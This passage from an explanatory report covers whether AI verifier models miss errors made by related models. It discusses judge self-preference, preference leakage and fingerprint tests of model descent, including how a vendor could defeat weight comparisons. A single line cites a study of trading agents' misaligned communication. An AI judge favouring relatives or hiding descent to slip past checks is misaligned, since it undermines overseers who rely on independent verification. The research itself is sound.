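To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare pairs of models that are equally accurate and similarly fine-tuned, some that share a corpus or teacher and some that don't. Nobody outside the companies can tell which commercial models share a corpus or teacher. Kim and colleagues could record the company because it is public, and the architecture because Hugging Face's models are open. Models with published recipes, such as Olmo 3 and Comma, would allow a fairer test, but there are few of them and they are weaker than the models most buyers use.

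Similar errors can still reveal some family relationships between models. When Bradley grouped the 37 models by their shared wrong answers alone, Anthropic's models formed one group and most of Meta's Llama models another. But the method also separated the chat version of Llama 3 70B from all the other models, including the base model Meta made it from. A buyer who relied on error patterns would have concluded that the two were unrelated. Bradley even suggests the chat version as the best choice for an independent second answer.

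Averages over thousands of general questions can also hide a specific inherited mistake. If Heron and Tern both learned the wrong notice period for a statute from Marl's answers, a general test is unlikely to include a question about it. The measured correlation between their errors could be quite low, and Tern would still let this one through.

A buyer can use the correlation between the reporter's and the verifier's errors on a particular task to estimate how many of the reporter's errors the verifier will miss, whatever the cause of the correlation. The cause matters when the buyer considers changing the verifier. If the two models fail together because they had the same teacher, a verifier with a different teacher should do better. But if the questions are hard for all language models, switching to another vendor's model will achieve little, and the buyer would do better to run a test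 or pay a person to check the answers.

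## Experiments in which a model judges its relatives

The studies of shared errors compare answers that models gave separately. A buyer also needs to know whether a verifier overlooks more mistakes when the reporter is a relative. Researchers have tested this by having one model, called the judge, grade answers from models that vary in how closely they are related to it. Most experiments found that judges were more lenient towards models that resembled them, but several from 2026 found no such effect.

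### Two reasons for a lenient grade

A judge may accept a relative's wrong answer because it has learned the same mistake. For example, Tern may have learned from Marl that the notice period in Heron's summary is 30 days instead of 60.

A judge may also favour a relative's style. Suppose Marl's answers always open with a one-sentence conclusion followed by a numbered list, and both Heron and Tern have picked up this layout. Tern might then rate Heron's summary above a plainer one from an unrelated model, whether or not either is correct.

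The two faults need different fixes. Rewriting Heron's summary in neutral prose before Tern grades it might remove the preference for style, but the 30-day mistake would remain. To catch it, Tern would need the text of the statute, or the law firm would need a different verifier.

### CAPA, a measure of similarity

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure of how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, then adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement.

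To allow for accurate models agreeing by both being right, CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option, and n the number of options:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂) / (n−1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 for models that agree no more than unrelated models would, and its maximum is 1.

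Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence and get 70 right. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they choose the same wrong option on 15 of the 20 questions, they agree on 75 questions, and CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.48. If they choose the same wrong option on only five, CAPA falls to about 0.27. The error correlation is 0.52 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each model was wrong. CAPA is therefore more relevant to a verifier that works out its own answer, since the verifier can still flag an error if its own answer is wrong in a different way.

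The CAPA formula assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. A wrong option that looks more plausible than the others will therefore raise CAPA even for two models with no common ancestor.

### Grades for similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral, with 7 billion to 72 billion weights, grade 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The team calculated accuracy and CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. The judges saw only the free-text answers and marked each one right or wrong without an answer key.

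All nine judges passed more answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge passed 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got more questions right on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

The correlation of 0.84 overstates the judges' leniency, because accurate models tend to be more similar to a capable judge and also deserve higher grades. Goel and colleagues therefore recalculated it while holding the graded model's multiple-choice accuracy constant. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine. Similarity therefore accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in grades that accuracy doesn't explain, based on the squares of these correlations. The link was weakest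 for Llama 3.3 70B and generally stronger for the small judges.

This control is imperfect because a model's multiple-choice accuracy can differ from its accuracy in free text. The team also notes that the experiment doesn't establish causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. Still, shared errors are a likely cause, because the questions had definite answers and the judges had to rely on their own knowledge. Shared style could also have contributed.

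The paper also compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy and found that the more accurate groups had higher CAPA. It included only pairs from different developers, to exclude the effect of one company reusing its own models. Models from different developers can still share ancestry, because developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models, as Hugging Face and Ai2 did with DeepSeek-R1.

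### Training on a weaker model's labels

Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, label training examples for models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They first fine-tuned each small model on the task so that it started out better than the larger one. They tested 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

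The larger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the small models that supplied their training labels scored 79.2%. After training on those labels, the larger models reached 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' answers had been less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

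The team also looked at test questions that the small model got wrong but the larger model could answer when trained on correct labels. After training on the small model's labels instead, the larger model still got 71.9% of these right. So the larger model often avoided the small model's mistakes, at least when it already had the knowledge to do so.

A student model can also learn from a judge's verdicts alone. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested models trained by reinforcement learning, with a judge supplying the rewards, on new questions that they could answer or decline. In 18 of 20 pairs of judges, a model answered more often on questions where only its own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. The influence of the particular judge was small, since a predictor with no information about the judge could anticipate almost as well which questions a model would decline.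 Even so, the effect makes a judge used in training a doubtful choice for checking the finished model.

### Preference leakage

In Goel and colleagues' first experiment, the judges and the models they graded were already similar for unknown reasons. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created the relationship between judge and graded model themselves. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used base models because the chat versions might already have learned from another company's chatbot. They then compared the resulting students two at a time on 1,305 questions from two public tests, with those students' teachers choosing the better answer.

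The preference leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. Its average is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 20% above that. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 60% under Gemini and 40% under GPT-4o, which also gives 20%. The score is the mean of the two results, 20%.

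The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students were evenly matched, each would have won about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. The score was 16.4% for the students of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern.

Gemini was therefore one of the judges in every pair with a clear effect. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it can't show whether both favoured their own students or only one did. Two judges could also score near zero without being neutral. If GPT-4o and Llama both favoured the same style, they would usually choose the same winner.

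Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. These tests used Mistral students.

| Relation of judge to teacher | Teachers | Judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% |
| The judge had trained the teacher, same prompts | Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
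| The judge had trained the teacher, new prompts | Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| Same series | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

A judge favoured its student's student almost as much as its own student. Marl and Heron are related in a similar way, since Marl generated training data for Basalt, from which Northgate made Heron. The effect was much weaker when the judge was only a relative of the teacher. Part of that drop may come from less consistent judging, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker models.

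The score rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and the team found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The score was only 5.2% when the teachers ranked pairs of answers instead of writing them. SmolLM3 has this weaker kind of link to GPT-4o, which ranked some of the answers SmolLM3 was trained on.

The judges couldn't recognise their students' writing. When Li and colleagues asked them whether a given answer came from their student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better when choosing between two answers. However, a small classifier trained on the three students' answers identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore carried traces of their teacher, but a buyer could not find them by asking the verifier whether the reporter's text came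 from a relative.

Some of those traces were stylistic. In a further test, another model rewrote the students' answers while keeping their content, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style and to 9.8% when it removed formatting. The score was lowest for mathematical questions and higher for writing and programming. But paraphrasing the answers did not reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students, measured against human verdicts. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of human-labelled examples cut that bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

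Some researchers now choose judges with these results in mind. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small models that summarise articles, excluded the teacher's and the student's families from its panel of three judges. The judges compared each summary with the original article, because comparing it with the teacher's summary would have rewarded imitation.

### Family preference in studies from 2026

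A judge can appear biased towards its own family when that family writes better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect can be large. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. The Qwen judge supported its own family 16 percentage points more than the others, while the Yi judge supported its own family about as much as the others. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

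The fairer comparison keeps the graded family the same and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, an advantage of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's advantage was also 7.6 points, Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. The advantage remained when the team accounted for which answers human readers preferred.

The judges also predicted answers from their own family more easily, assigning each token an average probability of about 50%, compared with about 25% for answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%. That fits a preference for familiar style, but Awuni and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove one, because a judge may also predict good answers more easily. Answer order was a further problem, as the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the team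 swapped the order.

These families date from 2024, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. Much of it comes from checks that researchers ran while studying something else. The clearest positive case is *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which measured the improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The gain was 1.42 points with a Claude judge, 1.00 with GPT-5.4 and 0.38 with GLM-5. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 differed by more than GPT-5.4 and the Claude judge did, so something other than self-preference could explain the Claude judge's higher figure.

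Other checks found no favouritism:

- *Remembered as Brief* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and a Qwen model check whether answers included certain critical facts. GPT-5.6 Luna found 62% of the facts in answers by its relative GPT-6 Luna, and the Qwen judge found 82%. GPT-5.6 Luna was also stricter than Qwen on other models, but by a smaller margin of 12 to 18 points.
- *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had a judge flag emails from AI agents acting as traders. The judge flagged agents running on its own model most often of all 13 models. Judges from two other families ranked the models in a similar order.
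- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ones for answers by Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models. The differences between family judges and other judges were small enough to be due to chance.

Two of these studies had judges score answers against set criteria, which may let style affect the scores less than asking which of two answers is better. This can't be the whole explanation, because Awuni and colleagues cite a study that found self-preference in criteria-based grading too. Judges also differ in overall strictness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of an AI dental hygiene coach, had five judges grade two student models. The judges' average correctness scores for one student ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, but no judge put the two students more than 0.036 apart.

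### Separating shared errors from shared style

An experiment has to examine right and wrong answers separately to tell the two faults apart. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model checked its own wrong answers and those of the other five, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a verifier that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept roughly 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

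This could still reflect a model's general preference for its own writing, so Jin and colleagues repeated the test on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the difference was about 18 points. General self-preference therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although the extra leniency towards wrong answers was not statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. Style may not explain the 10-point difference either, since a model that answered a question correctly will often reach the same answer when it checks.

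In another of their tests, the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, so style could not affect the result. Of 1,503 questions that a model had first got wrong, it got only 8.3% right the second time, and in 75.7% of cases it repeated the same error or gave a compatible one. Shared errors alone can therefore make the check almost useless when the reporter and verifier have the same weights, at least for small models and medical images. Some of the six models are relatives, such as Google's Gemma 4 and MedGemma. But Jin and colleagues compared each verifier's own errors with those of the other five models combined, which doesn't show whether a verifier was also more lenient towards a relative's errors.

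Verifiers from different companies may share fewer errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers of research reports and programming work. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the programming. These overlaps are low, but they don't show that the errors were independent. If two verifiers each made independent errors on 20% of items, both would be wrong on about 11% of the items that either got wrong.

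Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether changing the verifier helps in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. The test may also understate how many of its own mistakes Claude would miss, because Claude inserted these errors on instruction rather than making them unknowingly.

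A model can still usefully check its own work if the check adds something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a verifier with the same weights can compare several attempts at a task, concentrate on one disputed claim, or look up a source that the reporter never consulted. If the law firm gave Tern the statute along with Heron's summary, Tern could find the 60-day notice period in the statute even if it had learned from Marl that the period was 30 days.

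## Tests that detect descent from weights or outputs

A buyer who knew that two models were related could choose a different verifier, but vendors often don't disclose such relations. Researchers have therefore developed tests that look for a fingerprint, a measurable feature of a model's weights or outputs that survives in its descendants. The tests a buyer can run depend on their access to the models. Someone with both models' weights can compare them directly, while a customer of a commercial service may see only answers.

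### Comparing weights

The most direct test calculates the cosine similarity between the weights of the same layer in two models. Critics used this test to find Qwen's vision encoder in Naver's model. It works because most weights are spread evenly around zero. If two models started from different random weights, the products of their matching weights are negative about as often as positive, and in a layer of a million weights, the similarity is nearly always within 0.003 of zero.

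A fine-tuned model stays close to its base. If fine-tuning moves every weight by a random amount about a tenth of the typical weight's size, the similarity is still 0.995. Pruning removes weights so that a model needs less computing power to run. Setting the smaller half of the weights to zero leaves the similarity at about 0.96 if the weights follow a bell curve. A merge, which averages the weights of several models, also stays close to the base if all of them share one. The comparison fails for weights that are nearly all positive, which is why the layer-normalisation figure was misleading evidence against Upstage.

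Comparing weights by cosine similarity is also easy to defeat. The processing units in a layer have no natural order, so a vendor could shuffle them and make matching changes in the next layer. The model would give exactly the same answers, but the cosine similarity would drop to almost zero. Pruning whole units has a similar effect, because the weight tables then have different shapes and no longer line up.

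A test can compare invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when a vendor rearranges a model's weights in ways that don't affect its answers. For example, a language model decides how strongly one word affects another by multiplying a "query" by a "key", each calculated with its own weights. If the query weight is 0.6 and the key weight is 0.5, a vendor could double the first and halve the second without affecting the model's answers. The separate weights would no longer match the original, but their product would still be 0.30. HuRef, a method reviewed in *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), derives invariants of this general kind from a model's weight tables.

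The same review covers a method that reconstructs family trees from weights. Each round of fine-tuning moves a model further from its ancestor, so a program can measure the distances between many models and connect the closest ones. Distance alone doesn't show which of two models came first, so the program also needs evidence of their order, such as a property of the weights that changes steadily during training. Another method, SeedPrints, traces a model to the random numbers its pretraining started from. Wu and colleagues give no error rates for these methods.

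*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes weight-based fingerprints in general as vulnerable to fine-tuning, pruning and merging. The figures above suggest that light changes do little damage, while long further training or deliberate rearrangement does much more.

### Comparing activations

*REEF* (2024) avoids the problem of rearranged weights by comparing the two models' activations instead. A tester gives both models the same statements and records one layer's activations for each statement, after subtracting the average. The tester then builds a table for each model, with a row and a column for every statement. Each entry measures how alike the model's activations are for two of the statements. REEF's score, called centred kernel alignment, is the cosine similarity of the two tables. If K and L are the tables, and i and j are statements:

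score = sum of K(i,j) × L(i,j) / (√(sum of K(i,j)²) × √(sum of L(i,j)²))

Suppose a layer has only one unit, and its activations for three statements are −1, 0 and 1. Another model's are 2, 0 and −2. The numbers differ in size and sign, but in both models the first and third activations are opposites and the second lies halfway between them, so the score is 1. If the other model's activations were 1, −2 and 1, the score would be 0. Shuffling a layer's units doesn't affect the score, and the two layers can have different numbers of units, so a tester can still compare a pruned model with the original.

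*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) re-tested REEF on 34 models, using 200 statements. REEF ranked the possible sources of 22 derived models. The right source came first for 15 of them and in the top three for 21, so the top candidate was wrong about a third of the time. REEF's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, was 0.97 on one set of pairs and 0.95 on another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

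None of these tests can detect descent through data alone, because a student model that starts from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. Even if the law firm obtained the weights of its verifier, Tern, and of the chatbot Marl, the two models would probably look unrelated when compared.

### TokenPrint: comparing likely next words

TokenPrint, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, compares what models are likely to write next, so it can also be used on models that share no weights. The team tested it on 32 models from nine families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, whose relations were already known from their developers' documents. The method has five steps:

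1. The tester gives each model 250 unfinished sentences, called probes, on 13 subjects. Some are easy ("The capital of France is") and others less so ("The Treaty of Westphalia was signed in"). Twenty are about China and in Chinese. The team fixed the list before comparing any models.
2. For each probe, the tester records the 20 tokens that the model ranks as most likely to come next. The main version takes this ranking from a layer near the end of the model, which requires the weights.
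3. For each probe, the tester divides the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on at least one list. This is the Jaccard overlap. Two lists of 20 that share eight tokens contain 32 different tokens, so their overlap is 8/32, or 0.25.
4. The tester averages the overlap over all 250 probes to get the raw score.
5. The tester repeats the comparison with mismatched probes, for example one model's list for the capital of France and the other's for the Treaty of Westphalia, and subtracts the average overlap from the raw score.

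The last step corrects for words such as "the" and "a", which are likely after almost any opening. If mismatched lists typically share three tokens, their overlap is 3/37, or 0.08, and the corrected score in the example is 0.17. The mismatched overlap averages about 0.13 for pairs of Qwen2.5 models and 0.03 for pairs of Llama models, so without the correction, Qwen models would look more closely related than they are.

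| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other, a known base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer and generation, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relation | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top two averages rest on three pairs each, but the team also found the same-data result in models from other organisations, which makes it more reliable. The same-data pairs in the table are Pythia models. Other developers trained Cerebras-GPT and RWKV on the same corpus, the Pile. Cerebras-GPT has a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and RWKV has a different kind of architecture. In a version of the test that uses the models' final outputs, the corrected score with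 Pythia was 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT and 0.43 for RWKV, compared with 0.15 for six pairs with no documented relation.

The similarity also appeared early in training. Two Pythia models reached a corrected similarity score of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the right answer was among their 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of the factual probes. The similarity at that stage can't have come from knowing the same facts, and probably came from learning the same habits of wording.

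TokenPrint's main advantage for someone choosing a verifier is that it responds to a shared corpus as well as to shared weights. But the same-data models all trained on essentially one corpus, whereas commercial models share only part of their text, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure how the score changes with the amount of overlap. The score also doesn't measure shared mistakes, since two models can rank similar words highly without making the same errors in a contract summary.

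### Why one TokenPrint score can't settle a case

The averages in the table are well separated, but the scores of individual pairs overlap. The R1 student built on Llama has a raw score of only 0.29 with its own base model, while GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, which were pretrained separately on partly similar text, score 0.40. A tester who inferred shared weights from any score above 0.35 would miss the student's link to Llama and wrongly link GPT-2 to OPT. Correcting the scores would narrow this gap, but even the corrected averages are slightly higher for same-data pairs than for fine-tuned ones. A score of 0.34 could result from fine-tuning one model to make the other or from training both on the same corpus.

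Wu and colleagues therefore give no threshold for a yes-or-no verdict, and so no false-positive rate. Their AUC for separating pairs within a group of related models from pairs across groups was 0.85 with corrected scores. It was 0.90 with the raw scores from the models' final outputs, and 0.87 with only the five most likely tokens. A tester could use the method on a commercial service that reveals its five most likely tokens at each step, though many reveal none.

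The team recommends using the scores to narrow down the possible parents. It ranked 33 candidates for five of DeepSeek-R1's students, and the real base model came first once and second four times. The student whose base came first was built on a math version of Qwen2.5, while guessing from size and tokenizer would have pointed to the general version. The method always ranks some model first, even when the real parent isn't on the list. When the team removed the real bases, a model from the same developer came first for all five students.

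Compressing a model changes its fingerprint only slightly. A copy of one R1 student stored with eight bits per weight had a raw score of 0.92 with the original, and a four-bit copy had 0.85. A four-bit copy of a Qwen2.5 model scored 0.82 with its original, barely more than the 0.81 between that original and its base model.

### The order of the training text

TokenPrint can't distinguish shared data from shared weights, but a test based on the order of the training text can. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. The test relies on the fact that models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. It is named after the palimpsest, a reused parchment that still shows traces of older writing.

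Suppose Basalt's developer suspects that Northgate built Heron, the law firm's reporter, from Basalt. Before pretraining, the developer shuffled Basalt's training text at random and recorded the order. It now samples passages from that text at random and obtains the probability that Heron assigns to each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the developer divides each probability by the one from a reference model known to be unrelated to Basalt. It then calculates the rank correlation between these ratios and the passages' positions in Basalt's training.

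The null hypothesis, which the test tries to disprove, is that Heron is independent of Basalt's training run. If it is, Heron can't systematically favour passages that came late in Basalt's random order, even if both models were trained on exactly the same corpus. The p-value is the chance that an independent model would show a correlation at least as large as the measured one. With 100,000 passages, an independent model's correlation would usually be within about 0.003 of zero. A correlation of 0.02 is small, but it is more than six times that distance from zero, and an independent model would reach it less than once in a billion tests.

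The real correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia, and 25 had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Among 12 models descended from Ai2's OLMo models, every p-value was below 0.0001. For models with no connection to the tested Pythia training orders, including OLMo models and Llama 3, every p-value was above 0.1. The signal also persisted through further pretraining. The order of the first 70,000 training steps was still detectable in a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model after another 70,000 steps.

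The test also revealed a mistake in the public record of one Pythia model's training data. The model was supposedly trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but it matched the training order of the original version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The main obstacle is access to the training order. Ai2 and EleutherAI have published enough for outsiders to run the test on OLMo and Pythia, but most developers publish neither their training text nor its order. A company could run the test privately on a competitor's product. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to release everything could disclose part of the order, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

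Access to the suspect model is less of a problem. A tester can estimate the probabilities the test needs by prompting the model to continue each chosen passage and checking whether the next word matches. With one continuation for each of three million passages, a test on OLMo gave a p-value of 0.00016. The team estimated that a test on GPT-4.1 mini would have cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices.

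The test is much weaker if the tester has only text that the suspect model wrote. One version counts the short phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. With 19.2 million tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.0003. For a model that had trained for 43% longer, it was 0.29, which is no evidence of descent. A more sensitive version retrains copies of the ancestor on a reshuffled final part of its data and compares how well each copy predicts the suspect text. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

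### Stemma: distinctive wrong answers

A buyer usually can't get the training order or the suspect's weights. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect's answers to multiple-choice questions. It looks for unusual mistakes that the suspect shares with another model, as a teacher might when checking for copying in an exam. Shared right answers are weaker evidence, because two students who both studied could also share those.

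The tester asks the suspected ancestor, called the source, 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. The source gets each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a habit of choosing option A isn't mistaken for a preference for a particular answer. The tester keeps questions on which the source usually picks the same wrong option, prefers it to the alternatives, and differs from an unrelated model. The tester then selects the 40 with the strongest and most unusual wrong answers. The suspected descendant answers these 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of its 160 answers that match the source's.

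In one example, the source model was Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, its chat version chose the same option as the source 32 times, and an unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the chat version matched the source 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

The full benchmark has 56 public models in seven groups. Each group consists of a base model, its chat version and six other relatives, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged models. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 sources with all the other models, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Setting the threshold so that no more than 1% of unrelated pairs passed, they identified 87.8% of the related pairs, or 86 of the 98. They ran four earlier methods on the same pairs:

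| Method | What it compares | Related pairs identified, usual prompts | Related pairs identified, plain text for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Answers to eight fixed questions | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| LLMPrint | Preferences between pairs of words | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in answers after small changes to the question | 19.4% | 13.3% |
| Model Provenance Testing | The next word after 5,000 sentence openings | 19.4% | 81.6% |
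| Stemma | Distinctive wrong answers | 87.8% | 89.8% |

All the figures are for thresholds that let at most 1% of unrelated pairs pass. In the first comparison, base models received plain text, while most of the others received the question in the format that chatbots expect. This hurt Model Provenance Testing most, since the format affects the next word. With plain text throughout, its AUC was 0.988, against 0.965 for Stemma. The team also ran LLMPrint with far fewer calculations than its designers intended, because the full version would have taken over 240 days on one processor.

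A buyer couldn't use Stemma to check for every possible ancestor. Building the question set requires the source model's token probabilities, so either the source's weights must be public or the tester must be its developer. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the vendor wasn't trying to evade the test. A vendor who expected the test could train its model to answer MMLU questions differently.

The benchmark defines relatedness by weights. It counts a "distilled" model as a relative of the base model it started from and doesn't test for a link to its teacher. One Mistral model in the benchmark, judging by its name, learned from the R1 student built on Qwen. The benchmark labels it unrelated to every Qwen model, so a method that detected the Qwen-based teacher's influence would be marked wrong.

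### Several ancestors at once

Stemma compares a suspect with one source at a time, but a model can have several ancestors. Checking a long list of candidates one by one also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 unrelated candidates is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together and return a set of likely ancestors. Their method measures the distance between the suspect and each candidate, for instance by how often the two choose different next words after the same prompt. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect. To test this, the method repeatedly shuffles the candidates' results on each prompt and checks whether the closest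 candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, the method adds that candidate to the set and tests the remaining ones again.

Suppose a developer made model C from B, which another developer had made from A. Model C chooses a different next word from B on 30% of prompts, from A on 36%, and from each of 48 unrelated models on about 60%. The program first moves B into the set, then A. The remaining distances are all about 60%, so it stops and returns A and B.

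Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor among the candidates with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. They tested the method on 455 Hugging Face models with up to three billion weights. When there were two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members. These results used 100,000 prompts per model, and the team found that too few could push the success rate below the target.

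The null hypothesis isn't quite realistic, because unrelated models aren't equally distant from one another. The TokenPrint results show that models trained on the same data can be as close to each other as a base model is to its fine-tuned version, so a candidate that shares only a corpus with the suspect could end up in the set. Qiu and colleagues note that larger pools are more likely to contain models of the same family that resemble the true source.

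### Looking for a suspected teacher

There is much less evidence on detecting a teacher model. Wu and colleagues tried it with DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1. They used DeepSeek's commercial service to collect the model's first word on each probe 24 times, then compared the most frequent word with the first choices of 13 other models. R1's students matched it on 77% to 85% of the probes, two Qwen3 models on 86%, and InternLM, another Chinese model, on 85%.

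A tester who relied on this ranking would have suspected Qwen3 of learning from DeepSeek before any of R1's known students. The students didn't stand out as a group (p = 0.13). However, the student built on Llama agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of probes, compared with 69% for the Llama model itself, which suggests that distillation moved it towards DeepSeek. This is only one pair, and the student's teacher was R1, not V3.

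It is easier to identify a model's teacher with a short list of candidates and examples of what each one's students write. The classifier in Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage had both, because the researchers had made all the students themselves. In a real case, the model might have several teachers, or one that was not in the classifier's training data.

The developer of a teacher model can also watermark its outputs, for example by making the model slightly favour words from a secret list. A student trained on enough of this text might favour the same words, and the developer could check for this. Wu and colleagues cite research on whether such marks survive distillation, but Kuditipudi and colleagues note that further fine-tuning often destroys a watermark. A buyer couldn't run this check, because only the developer has the list.

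### Checking which model a service provides

A commercial service may not run the model it advertises. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some customers' requests to Claude. If so, testing the advertised model's weights would reveal nothing about the answers to those requests.

If the advertised model's weights are public, a buyer can test the service with a Stemma question set made from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of use by changing models' setup but not their weights. They instructed models to answer as a teacher or as Stephen Hawking, asked for step-by-step reasoning, added retrieved documents, and varied how randomly the models chose words. At a 1% false-positive rate, they identified 93.5% of the related pairs. But Stemma counts all relatives as matches, so it wouldn't reveal that a service had replaced a model with a compressed copy or a different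 fine-tuned version.

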